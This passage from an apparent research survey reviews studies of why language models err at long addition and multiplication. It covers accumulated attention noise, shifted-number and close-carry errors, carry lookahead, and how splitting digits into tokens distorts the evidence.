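In *A model of errors in transformers*, Suvrat Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli explain differently why models fail at long tasks. They start from attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token affects the next one. To write one digit of a sum, a model needs only two digits and a carry. If its attention is slightly misdirected, every irrelevant digit also contributes a little, and these contributions grow with the length of the problem.

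They compare the model with an imaginary network that does the task perfectly. The difference between the two networks' internal results is an error with q independent components, each following a normal distribution whose width grows in proportion to the task's length c. The model writes a wrong token when the total size of this error crosses a threshold. The probability that it never does so is

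accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. The ratio is the probability that the sum of the squares of q standard normal variables is below q/(rc²).

The parameter r measures noise relative to the threshold. The typical error reaches the threshold at a length of 1/√r. For reversing a list, that length is about 61 items for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 141 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The parameter q represents the number of directions in which the model could plausibly err, such as the wrong digits that compete with the right one. A larger q makes accuracy fall more abruptly.

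When q is 2, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this curve, for 1/√r = 50, to independent slips that give the same accuracy at length 50.

| Length | Independent slips | Accumulated noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 100% |
| 25 | 80% | 98% |
| 50 | 63% | 63% |
| 100 | 40% | 22% |
| 200 | 16% | 6% |

Accumulated noise barely reduces accuracy on short tasks, while independent slips reduce it somewhat at every length. Raju and Netrapalli report that a formula of the form (1 − p)^n, which assumes independent slips, fits their data poorly.

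They tested Flash, Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with written reasoning, on about 200,000 prompts. The eight tasks were reversing lists, repeatedly multiplying and adding, choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum, listing Tower of Hanoi moves, ordinary addition, addition by a prescribed algorithm, binary addition, and multiplying numbers by 7869. For the number-choosing and Tower of Hanoi tasks, the prompt supplied the algorithm. The formula fitted nearly every combination of task and model well, but it overestimated Flash's accuracy on short lists.

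A good fit to a smooth decline is modest evidence for the mechanism. Guo's rising error rate also makes accuracy fall faster than independent slips would, and Raju and Netrapalli found that their formula fitted about equally well if the noise grew with the square root of the length. They preferred noise proportional to length because it gave smaller values of q, which were easier to interpret. Even with that choice, q on the multiply-and-add task was 13.9 for Flash, 2.8 for DeepSeek and 1.0 for Pro, although all three had the same possible wrong answers.

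A change to the prompt more directly supports the idea that misdirected attention causes the errors. The researchers told Flash to write numbers as polynomials before multiplying, so that a power of x marked each digit's place. These labels should help if the idea is right, and Flash became more accurate than Pro was with the ordinary prompt. However, the polynomials also changed the procedure, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

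The theory also complicates the idea of a slip, because errors vary randomly across inputs but are fixed for any one input. Such an error would recur whenever the model was given the same problem in the same form, yet it could not be predicted from any faulty step. In practice, the models also generate their reasoning by sampling before they answer, so repeated runs can still differ.

### The case where the formula failed

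On ordinary addition, the formula fitted Flash and DeepSeek but failed completely for Pro, whose accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro was using different algorithms at different lengths. Their formula assumes one set of internal settings for all lengths, so it would not fit a model that switched algorithms.

They tested this by telling the model which method to use. The new prompt avoided the word "addition" and asked the model to "manipulate" two numbers. The model had to split each number into digits, reverse the two lists, pair the digits, add each pair and pass the carries along, writing out the result of every stage. With this prompt, all three models' accuracy, including Pro's, followed the formula.

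The result supports the suspicion but doesn't prove it, because the prompt changed several things at once. It separated digits that might otherwise have shared a token, and it made the model write down intermediate results. Either change could have made the model more reliable without changing its algorithm. DeepSeek, which had fitted the formula all along, also improved, with its 1/√r rising from about 16 digits to 32. Pro's q was 0.56, which can't be a literal count of error directions because it is less than one. A low q describes an unusually gradual decline, which could come from mixing several procedures that break down at different lengths, so Pro may not have followed the prescribed method every time.

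The wrong answers would be better evidence of switching than the accuracy curve. Suppose a network skips zeros when borrowing (Borrow-Across-Zero) on 70 per cent of the relevant items, and on the other 30 per cent adds the ten without taking it from anywhere (Stops-Borrow-At-Zero). On 305 − 117, the first bug gives 98 and the second gives 198. An investigator who tests only for Borrow-Across-Zero will find that it accounts for 70 per cent of the answers, and may wrongly dismiss the rest as slips. The rest all match Stops-Borrow-At-Zero, which real slips would rarely do. If the choice between the two bugs also depends on the length or wording of the problem, the investigator can use fresh items to confirm what makes the network switch.

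## What language models get wrong in long addition and multiplication

Researchers have studied large models' errors most thoroughly for addition. The Google study *AI-rithmetic* tested seven systems, all from 2025 or earlier, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used 100 random problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits, with both numbers the same length. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." This prompt doesn't necessarily stop a reasoning model from writing a hidden chain of thought first, so the results may not show what each model does in a single forward pass.

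A response counted as correct if the right sum appeared anywhere in it. Even so, accuracy fell well below 100 per cent on long numbers for every system except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. The decline was uneven, and models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones.

### Shifted numbers and borderline carries

Most of the wrong answers match one of two faults in ordinary long addition. In a *misalignment error*, the model shifts one number sideways. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but if the second number starts one place too far to the right, the sum becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. The study therefore counts a wrong answer that begins with 567900 as a misalignment. It excludes answers that just copy one of the two numbers.

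*Close-carry errors* happen when a column, including any carry into it, sums to 9 or 10. In 3,252 + 2,146 = 5,398, the tens column sums to 9, and a model that carries anyway writes 4 instead of 3 in the hundreds place. In 3,256 + 2,146 = 5,402, a carry from the units raises the tens column to 10, and a model that fails to carry writes 3 instead of 4. The study looks for these mistakes only at the first wrong digit from the left.

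| Developer | Model | Share of errors that fit either class |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 77.5% |

Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made close-carry errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly made misalignment errors. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 1.5 times as long as the correct sum and sometimes had thousands of digits.

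The close-carry rule ignores the answer's digits after the first wrong one, so it could include answers that went wrong in some other way. Two results reduce this concern. Close-carry answers usually differed from the correct sum in only a few digits, and the two combinations of first wrong digit and next column sum that define a close-carry error were much more common than any other.

Misalignments seem to depend partly on how a model groups digits. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was divisible by three, which fits the way it splits digits into groups of three, with any leftover digits in a shorter group at the end. The misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also followed a three-digit cycle, a pattern that a child adding on paper would have no reason to show.

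### Predicting a carry from the right

Close-carry errors probably have a different cause. A model writes a sum from the left, and under the lookahead rule it checks only the next column for a carry, guessing if the digits there sum to 9. Baeumel and colleagues supported this explanation by training probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's activations. While Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B were writing the first digit of a three-digit sum, the probes identified the last digit less than 24 per cent of the time and the middle digit noticeably more often.

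Llama-3-8B writes three digits at a time, so the researchers gave it six-digit sums such as 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016. The first three digits of the answer depend on a carry that starts in the tens column and passes through the hundreds. Llama often got the thousands digit wrong on such sums, but not when the carry started in the hundreds. This suggests that its lookahead also extends only one digit beyond the digits it is writing.

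Adding more numbers makes the guess harder. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits sum to 28 and the units could carry anything from 0 to 3, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3. The researchers calculate that the rule gets the first digit right 87.8 per cent of the time with four numbers, but only 55.5 per cent with ten. The models did somewhat worse than the calculated rates on sums of eight or more numbers, which the researchers suspect were rare in training.

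A one-column lookahead can't fully explain how larger models add. With random digits, about one column in ten sums to 9 before any carry, and half the guesses in those cases would be wrong, so the rule would get only about 38 per cent of 20-digit sums completely right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99.8 per cent on the sums of up to 20 digits that Yan and colleagues set, so it must have used a longer lookahead or written out some working. Baeumel and colleagues tested only models with seven or eight billion parameters, and leave open whether larger ones use a longer lookahead.

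### A guess or a noisy estimate

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer another explanation for borderline errors. They suggest that a model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. If the digits in the next column sum to r₁, those in the column after that to r₂, and so on, this *carry potential* is

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

The true carry is the whole-number part of Φ. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits sum to 14 and the units digits to 11, so Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. Random noise in the model's estimate of Φ rarely changes the carry when Φ is 1.51, but when Φ is 0.98 it could easily push the estimate past 1 and produce a carry of 1 instead of 0.

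To test this, the researchers had Qwen3-4B solve 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and examined its activations. The activations changed gradually with Φ, and errors clustered where Φ was near a whole number. When the model wrote a wrong digit, its activations often still contained the right information. A separate program could correct many errors by reading the column sum and carry potential from the activations and checking whether they were consistent.

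This account fits the definition of a close carry, because when a model adds two numbers, a column sums to 9 or 10 exactly when Φ is within about a tenth of 1. The lookahead rule predicts errors in only some of those cases. For example, if the next column's digits sum to 10 without an incoming carry, the rule carries correctly, while a noisy estimate may not. The table compares the chance of a wrong hundreds digit in four sums, assuming noise with a standard deviation of 0.05.

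| Sum | Tens digits | Φ | Lookahead rule | Noisy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,252 + 2,146 = 5,398 | 5 + 4 | 0.98 | 50% | 34% |
| 3,250 + 2,140 = 5,390 | 5 + 4 | 0.90 | 50% | 2% |
| 3,248 + 2,147 = 5,395 | 4 + 4 | 0.95 | 0% | 16% |
| 3,260 + 2,140 = 5,400 | 6 + 4 | 1.00 | 0% | 50% |

*AI-rithmetic* counts all four as close carries, so its totals can't be used to distinguish the two accounts. The sets of 100 problems that Baeumel and colleagues wrote provide some evidence. When the middle digits summed to 9, Mistral got the first digit right 77 per cent of the time if a carry arrived from the units and 71 per cent if none did. Gemma scored 81 and 86 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent in both cases, while noise at the level in the table would give roughly 68 and 76 per cent with random digits. The noise estimate is closer to the models' scores, but it also predicts two or three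 errors per hundred in some of the other sets, where the models made at most one. A larger test on sums like those in the table could show which account is right.

### Do the errors happen independently?

*AI-rithmetic* also tests whether one close-carry error makes another more likely. It uses problems with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and keeps only those that the model got right or got wrong through a close-carry error. It then chooses an error rate p per close carry to match the model's overall accuracy, and counts how many close carries the model handled correctly before its first error. If p were 5 per cent and errors were independent, the model would get 46 per cent of the problems right, make its first error at the first close carry in 5 per cent, and make it at the fifteenth in 2.4 per cent.

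The observed counts were often close to this pattern, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models made fewer errors than expected at the last close carry, perhaps because few digits remained to its right. No carry can arrive in the units column, so a model doesn't have to predict one there.

This seems to conflict with *A model of errors in transformers*, which found that the formula for independent errors fitted poorly and proposed that errors at different digits share accumulated noise. Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but *AI-rithmetic* excluded misalignments from this test and kept the number of close carries fixed, while the other study counted every wrong answer and varied the length. Both findings could be right if p stays constant within a 75-digit sum but is higher in longer sums. Estimating p separately at several lengths would test this.

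The pattern of first errors is also a weak test for shared noise, meaning noise that affects some whole problems more than others. Suppose that p is 10 per cent on half the problems and 1 per cent on the rest. Someone who assumed a single rate would estimate it at 4.1 per cent and expect that share of answers to fail at the first close carry, but 5.5 per cent would. A few hundred problems are too few to detect this difference reliably, so near-independence in these data doesn't rule out shared noise.

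Misalignments may also help explain why the noise formula failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition. Most of Pro's errors in *AI-rithmetic* were misalignments, and a mixture of misalignments and carry errors could make accuracy erratic even if the model used the same algorithm throughout. The formula's proposers suspected instead that the model had changed algorithms.

### Errors in single digits

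*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers and found that most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of wrong answers had a single wrong digit, which was often not the last one. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, a model that makes such errors is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834. If the model stored the total as one approximate quantity, its wrong answers should instead be close to the right one.

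Wrong carries would produce many, but not all, errors of this kind. The hundreds digits in that example already sum to 7, so no missing carry could reduce the answer to 633. The model also made digit-related errors when it didn't have to add. Levy and Geva asked Llama which of two numbers was larger when they differed in only one digit. It was wrong 6 per cent of the time when the units differed, 3 per cent for the tens and 8 per cent for the hundreds. A model comparing approximate sizes should have made the fewest errors when the hundreds differed.

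Probes could recover all of a number's digits from Llama's activations with 91 per cent accuracy, but almost never its exact value as a single quantity. The researchers then altered the activations to change one digit by five, such as turning 375 into 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of attempts. That rate is far above the 0.1 per cent expected from a random replacement, but low enough to suggest that the model also stores numbers in other ways.

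Other studies have looked for the steps of addition inside models. Yao Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, found that probes could read column sums and carries from the middle layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before the result appeared in later layers. This order resembles long addition, but the model may not use everything a probe can read. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, traced carries to a few attention heads that each handle carries of a different length. This looks more like a set of local rules, and helps explain why models fail on long chains of carries.

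### Rules that models break

Yan and colleagues tested models with swapped numbers, unfamiliar symbols and varying lengths, and argue from the results that the models have no general rule for addition. Repeated sampling weakens the evidence from swapped numbers for some models. With greedy decoding, Llama 3 8B got A + B right but B + A wrong for 11,918 of 50,000 pairs. When the researchers sampled ten answers to each version and counted only differences that held in all ten, just one pair remained, so most of the failures were probably near ties between tokens. Llama 3.3 70B still showed a consistent difference in 1,771 pairs, which is hard to attribute to chance.

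Yan and colleagues also tried telling models the rules of addition, with worked examples. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on carries, as judged by another model, fell from 74 per cent to between 38 and 55 per cent, depending on the prompt. When the model was asked to explain its method before calculating, its accuracy was 72 per cent. They take the drop as a sign that the model relies on familiar patterns. The drop could also mean that a small model is bad at following long instructions, since the prompt changed both the method and the amount of text the model had to handle.

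*Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by studying how models learn. It reports that models first learn shortcuts that depend on few tokens, and add more complicated ones only later in training.

### Why multiplication is harder

In addition, each column contains one digit from each number. In multiplication, a column may need many products. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counting from zero at the units, the total for column k is

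Tₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ (over all i + j = k) + ⌊Tₖ₋₁/10⌋

The digit to write is the remainder when Tₖ is divided by 10. When both numbers have four digits, the columns contain 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 products, so computing the middle digits takes the most information.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small network directly on four-digit multiplication. It got less than 1 per cent of the problems right. It quickly learned the last two digits and the first digit of the answer, and later the third from the end, but never the four in between. A larger network with 12 layers failed in the same way. Both networks wrote the answer starting from the units, so they never had to predict a carry from digits they had yet to write, and limited lookahead can't explain the failure.

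A network of the same size reached 100 per cent accuracy when its training examples at first included written steps, which the researchers gradually removed. Its first layer stored products of digit pairs, and its second layer retrieved the ones needed for each column. Probes could read the column total Tₖ much more accurately from this network than from the one that failed. Another network, trained without written steps but with the extra task of predicting these totals, also learned to multiply. A network of that size could therefore represent a working method, so the original failure came from how the network learned.

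Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that multiplication needs distant digits only because networks usually receive the numbers in a single line. Wei arranged the products of binary digits on a grid, so that each step involved only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters, trained on numbers of up to 6 bits, then multiplied every tested pair correctly, including numbers of 4,096 bits. This shows that the layout matters a great deal, but the network also had less to learn, because the grid already contained every digit product and the training showed the correct next state after each step. Five other networks learned the single steps perfectly on the same grid but failed when they had to repeat the steps.

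Multiplication errors also look different from addition errors. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems and tested whether Wen's noisy carry estimate could explain the mistakes. For Qwen3.5-2B on pairs of two-digit numbers, the estimate predicted error rates less accurately than using the average rate everywhere. Carry potential is much larger in multiplication, reaching 17 in the tens column of 99 × 99, and noise in the individual products may obscure any clustering near whole numbers.

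When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, it was usually off by an even amount. This was true of 92.7 per cent of 3,542 wrong tens digits, compared with about 44 per cent expected by chance. For example, the correct answer to 67 × 48 is 3,216, so 3,236 would fit this pattern but 3,226 would not. In the two highest columns, where the samples were smaller, most wrong digits were off by one.

Neither a lost carry nor a one-column lookahead predicts errors that preserve whether a digit is odd or even. A heuristic ensemble could produce such errors if its rule for odd and even digits were more reliable than its rules for exact digits. Bai's successful network also represented odd and even digits as two separate groups. But the error pattern was much weaker in two other Qwen models and absent from the Llama and Gemma models, so it isn't a general feature of how language models multiply. The Llama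 and Gemma models got fewer than 30 per cent of the problems right, and Bolton and colleagues suggest that near-random answers may have hidden a similar pattern.

Writing out the steps can move the difficulty to a different step. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a small network that split 983 × 43 into six products, from 900 × 40 to 3 × 3. It calculated such products correctly, including the zeros, but failed when it had to add them all in one step, and it scored zero on multi-digit multiplication. Someone who looked only at its final answers might blame the multiplication instead of the addition.

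### Long addition or local rules

Models may make addition errors because they carry out long addition and sometimes slip, or because they use local rules that work for most columns but fail at borderline sums. Misalignments fit both explanations. A long run of digits is correct for the shifted numbers, so the model must have added column by column with the wrong digits paired, but it could have done this by long addition or by local rules. Misalignments therefore give little evidence about where the carries come from.

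The carry errors are more informative. A model that ran long addition and occasionally lost a carry would lose the one from 8 + 7 as often as the one from 6 + 4. With random digits, only about 19 per cent of the columns that produce a carry sum to exactly 10, so about four-fifths of lost carries should come from larger sums. The model would also probably add false carries no more often in columns that sum to 9 than in columns that sum to 3. Because the errors are concentrated in columns that sum to 9 or 10, they are better explained by local estimates of the carry than by long addition with random slips.

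Nearly independent errors don't help much in choosing between the two explanations, because a careless calculator and a local rule could each fail at every borderline column separately. The best explanation combines parts of both. Models seem to add digits in columns, as in long addition, but estimate carries from nearby digits instead of passing them along from the right. The evidence for this is weaker for GPT-5, because more than a third of its errors fit neither class.

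### With written reasoning and with code

Written reasoning should help with carries, because a model can start from the right and record each one. Yan and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained to reason in the style of DeepSeek R1. The original handled carries correctly in 22 per cent of ordinary sums but only 0.25 per cent of sums with unfamiliar symbols for digits. The reasoning version was still unreliable, at 44 and 35 per cent, but its much smaller drop suggests that it had learned a more general procedure.

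The three reasoning models in *A model of errors in transformers* still became less accurate as sums and products got longer. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) lists a close-carry error, confusing column sums of 9 and 10, among the common mistakes in small models' written steps for four-digit multiplication.

Bolton and colleagues note that newer commercial models are better at arithmetic and often use a calculator or code for large numbers, though they still make some mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was nearly perfect even at lengths where it often failed without it, because it usually wrote a short Python program to do the sum. Its remaining errors came from not running any code or from miscopying the program's answer. Diagnosing how a model itself adds therefore requires switching such tools off.

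## How the splitting of numbers into tokens distorts the evidence

Many language models read and write numbers in groups of digits, rather than one digit at a time as a child does when adding on paper. This grouping can cause errors that look like faults in the model's arithmetic procedure.

### Where the cuts fall

A *tokenizer* divides text into tokens before a model processes it. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. This splits numbers arbitrarily, so 710 might become one token and 711 two. Many developers have therefore added fixed rules for numbers. Some make every digit a separate token. Others have a token for every string of one, two or three digits and cut longer numbers into threes from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830 / 208 / 0, whereas commas group the digits from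 the right, as in 8,302,080.

The direction matters most when a sum has more digits than either of the numbers added.

| | Cut from the left | Cut from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 / 208 / 0 | 8 / 302 / 080 |
| Second number | 352 / 945 / 6 | 3 / 529 / 456 |
| Sum | 118 / 315 / 36 | 11 / 831 / 536 |

With cuts from the right, each group in the answer is the sum of the two groups above it, plus any carry: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. With cuts from the left, the extra digit moves every boundary in the answer by one place. The group 118 comes from the first two digits of 830 and 352. In the next group, 315, the 3 comes from the last digits of 830 and 352, plus a carry, and the 15 comes mostly from the first two digits of 208 and 945. The model therefore has to take its tokens apart and recombine the pieces.

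Splitting numbers from the left also makes place value harder to work out. *IGC* (2025) points out that in Llama 3.1, where a digit falls within the tokens depends on the length of the whole number. For example, the token 830 stands for 830 thousand in 830208 but for 8.3 million in 8302080.

### The fourth digit

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, were the first to measure this effect systematically. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to add numbers of seven to nine digits in 90 problems, after showing them eight solved examples. Both models' tokenizers grouped digits from the left. OpenAI's interface accepted only text, so the researchers could not choose the tokens directly. Instead, they added commas, as in 8,302,080, to make the tokenizers group digits from the right. This worked because no token contained both digits and a comma. With the commas, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from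 75.6 to 97.8 per cent, and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 per cent.

Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hashes (as in 8#302#080) worked about as well as commas, which suggests that commas didn't help only because they are common in ordinary text. The researchers also tested whether the extra tokens helped by giving the model more computation to use. They put separators at the left-hand cuts, or added spaces around the plus and equals signs, but neither change closed the gap.

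They then tested GPT-3.5 on a larger set with controlled lengths. Without commas, it got 844 of 900 sums right when the answer was as long as at least one of the numbers added, but 33 of 400 when the answer was longer than both. Apart from two invalid answers, every failure had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The sizes of the errors in the fourth digit were spread fairly evenly, though off-by-one errors were slightly more common. The number of carries made no clear difference.

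In the example above, the fourth digit is the 3 that begins the answer's second group, although the digits that produce it are in the question's first groups. This suggests that the shifted boundaries caused the errors. However, 600 of the 900 easier sums combined numbers of different lengths, whose boundaries also fell in different places, and GPT-3.5 got at least 90 per cent of those right. It could apparently add numbers with mismatched boundaries accurately as long as the answer's boundaries matched those of one of the numbers being added.

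Singh and Strouse take the regularity of the errors as a sign of a systematic algorithm, as psychologists do with bugs in children's arithmetic. But no small change to long addition would produce these errors. A lost carry, for example, would make the digit exactly one too small. The same model also usually added correctly when the numbers in the question had commas.

The remaining errors do look like bad carries. A digit was off by one in 24 of the 25 wrong answers with commas, and in 53 of the 56 wrong answers to the easier sums without commas. In 75 of these 77 cases, the wrong digit was the last in its token, which is the digit that receives any carry from the next token.

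### Tokenizers since 2024

When Singh and Strouse wrote, PaLM, Llama 2 and Mistral all used one token per digit. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits, while Qwen models use one token per digit. For closed models, *AI-rithmetic* relied partly on the token counts that developers report. Gemini 2.5 uses one token per digit. Claude Opus 4.1 uses one for every three digits, rounded up, but this count would be the same whether the digits were grouped from the left or the right.

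The effect of grouping on accuracy nearly disappeared in the June 2023 version of GPT-4, then grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume was a smaller model. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) found that by 2025 most leading models could add numbers of up to 15 significant digits almost perfectly. Grouping should now matter mainly for smaller models and for longer numbers, where GPT-5, for example, does better at lengths divisible by three.

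### One procedure, different errors

The same procedure can produce different errors in models that split numbers into tokens differently. Suppose two models both use the one-column lookahead rule on 214,356 + 322,147 = 536,503. The tens digits sum to 9, so a model that writes single digits has to guess the hundreds digit, and half the time it answers 536,403. A model that writes three digits at a time produces 503 as one token and doesn't have to guess. It looks ahead only once, to the hundreds column, where 3 + 1 is too small to cause a carry.

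Tokenization may distort misalignment errors in a similar way. In *AI-rithmetic*, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models most often shifted it by one. In each case, the shift is one token long. A model that matches each token with the one next to the correct token could make either error, depending on its tokenizer. An investigator who looked only at the digits would record two different bugs.

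A tokenizer can also affect which procedure a model learns. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, argue that the tokens of the answer matter most, because training rewards a model for one output token at a time. A model that writes 578 as a single token has to work out all three digits at once and gets no credit for getting only two right. They trained four versions of a small network on three-digit addition, with digits in reverse order so that carries never required looking ahead. The table shows the average accuracy of the five best saved copies of each version.

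| | Answer in single digits | Answer as one token |
|---|---|---|
| Question in single digits | 100% | 98.9% |
| Question in whole numbers | 98.6% | 85.3% |

The researchers conclude that the format of the question hardly matters, because networks with the same answer format learned at similar rates. The accuracies support this less clearly, since the question's format made a difference of nearly 14 points when the answer was one token. The networks' activations are better evidence. Just before the answer began, probes could read all three of its digits in the networks that wrote it as one token, but only the units digit, which came first, in the networks that wrote one digit at a time.

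Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found another effect of this kind. When numbers span several three-digit tokens and the groups line up, each token of the answer is

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ) mod 1000

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the matching groups and γᵢ is a carry of 0 or 1. Networks trained on such sums all came to represent numbers in much the same way, including whether they were even and what their last digit was. When every number and sum fitted into one token, the representations varied with the training method and the random starting point. One of these networks never learned to add beyond its training examples.

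Two models with different tokenizers may use different procedures, which researchers often overlook when comparing them. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers, while 83 compared models that split them differently without mentioning the difference.

Individual tokens can also cause errors. A model with three-digit tokens learns a separate representation for each number up to 999, and some are less precise than others. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that this imprecision explains some arithmetic errors, and that correcting the representations made models more accurate. An investigator might mistake these errors for evidence of a heuristic that applies only to particular numbers.

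### Separating the format from the procedure

The most direct control is to change only the grouping of digits within one model. With an open model, a researcher can supply the tokens directly, without inserting commas. Zheng, Liu and colleagues did this in *Broken Tokens?* (2025), testing Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. Grouping the digits from the right raised accuracy from 36.5 to 70.2 per cent, with no further training. About half of the model's original errors depended on how the digits were grouped.

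A drop in accuracy after regrouping is harder to interpret, because unfamiliar tokens can lower accuracy on their own. When Zheng and colleagues split all the text into single characters, the same model kept 79 per cent of its usual performance across 20 general benchmarks. Separators in unusual places can also cause errors. When Singh and Strouse used separators to group digits from the left, GPT-3.5 sometimes added zeros to the short last group, as if digits were missing.

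Adding a leading zero also moves the boundaries. The earlier example becomes 083 / 020 / 80 plus 035 / 294 / 56, which has the same boundaries as the answer, 118 / 315 / 36. The fourth-digit error should disappear if mismatched boundaries cause it, but remain if the model has a general difficulty with sums that carry into a new leading place.

Writing the numbers in words removes the digit tokens, but the model then has to translate the words into quantities, and the English names for thousands and millions group the digits from the right, as commas do. An error that persists after this change is good evidence of a faulty procedure. If the error disappears, the original grouping could have caused it, or the words could have prompted the model to use another method.

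Changes of notation can also affect a model without regrouping any digits. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) tested arithmetic in six number formats. Some models did as well or better with correctly placed commas, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently badly with formatted numbers. Each digit is a separate token in that model, so commas could not have changed how its digits were grouped. Studies that use commas as a control should therefore also test them on a model with single-digit tokens.

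A model can also change how digits are grouped into tokens by rewriting the numbers in its written reasoning. When Singh and Strouse had GPT-3.5 repeat each problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the question already had commas. Adding commas only to the answer helped less. A reasoning model could reformat numbers this way in a hidden chain of thought, where an investigator would not see the format.

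When the same fault appears in models with different tokenizers, tokenization is less likely to be its main cause. Baeumel and colleagues found lookahead errors in Gemma and Mistral, which give each digit its own token, and also in Llama 3, which groups digits. Grouping is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of those errors.

The same comparison is evidence against grouping as the cause of misalignments. In *AI-rithmetic*, the models that read single digits misaligned numbers more often overall than those that read groups. *AI-rithmetic* suggests that longer tokens may reduce misalignments, and that the harm comes from mixing tokens of different lengths. It is plausible that longer tokens help, because a 75-digit number has 75 tokens to keep in order if each digit is separate, but only 25 if the digits are grouped in threes. However, the models also differ in size and training, so the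 comparison can't isolate the effect of the tokenizer.

Singh and Strouse wanted researchers to train one model several times with different tokenizers. *Number Cookbook* (2024) did so with fairly small models, comparing tokens of one, two and three digits. Single-digit tokens gave the best accuracy, including on problems outside the range used in training. The gap narrowed in larger models, but longer tokens never gave a clear advantage. If single-digit tokens do increase misalignments, the harm did not outweigh their benefits in these models.

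### Numbers as single tokens

Some researchers have tried to avoid splitting numbers at all. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FoNE*, represent each number as one token made of sine and cosine waves with different periods. On their project page, Zhou and colleagues give the example of 12345.6789, which takes five tokens in GPT-4, ten in Llama 2 and one in their system. Each wave turns the number x into an angle θx, and adding two numbers only requires adding their angles:

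e^(iθx) · e^(iθy) = e^(iθ(x + y))

This operation involves no carries, so none can be lost. Zhou and colleagues report 100 per cent accuracy on over 100,000 test examples. Their method reached 99 per cent accuracy on six-digit decimal addition with 1/64 of the training data that ordinary tokens needed.

Multiplication has no such shortcut. Kreitner and colleagues compared several methods in small models, using numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Models using FoNE learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division. The researchers' own method, BitTokens, stores each number as the 64 binary digits that computers use for decimals. Models using it were nearly perfect at comparing numbers and at all four basic operations.

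Errors remained on tasks that need several operations, and every method had trouble with powers and standard deviations. Ordinary tokens did better on averages than single-token methods, which Kreitner and colleagues attribute to the extra forward passes a model gets when it writes an answer as several tokens. These methods have also not replaced ordinary tokenizers. *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?* tested regrouped digits, special number encodings and models that read raw bytes, and none improved on the usual trade-off between arithmetic and general language ability.

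With one token per number, a model can't pair the wrong groups of digits, but it may still have to align the numbers. BitTokens uses a binary form of scientific notation, with some bits for a number's size and others for its digits. The simplest way to add two such numbers is to shift one until their sizes match. A shift that was wrong by one place would double or halve the shifted number, so if 100 were shifted, 300 + 100 could become 500 or 350. Someone looking for decimal misalignments would not recognise either error.

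## When familiar answers intrude on altered tasks

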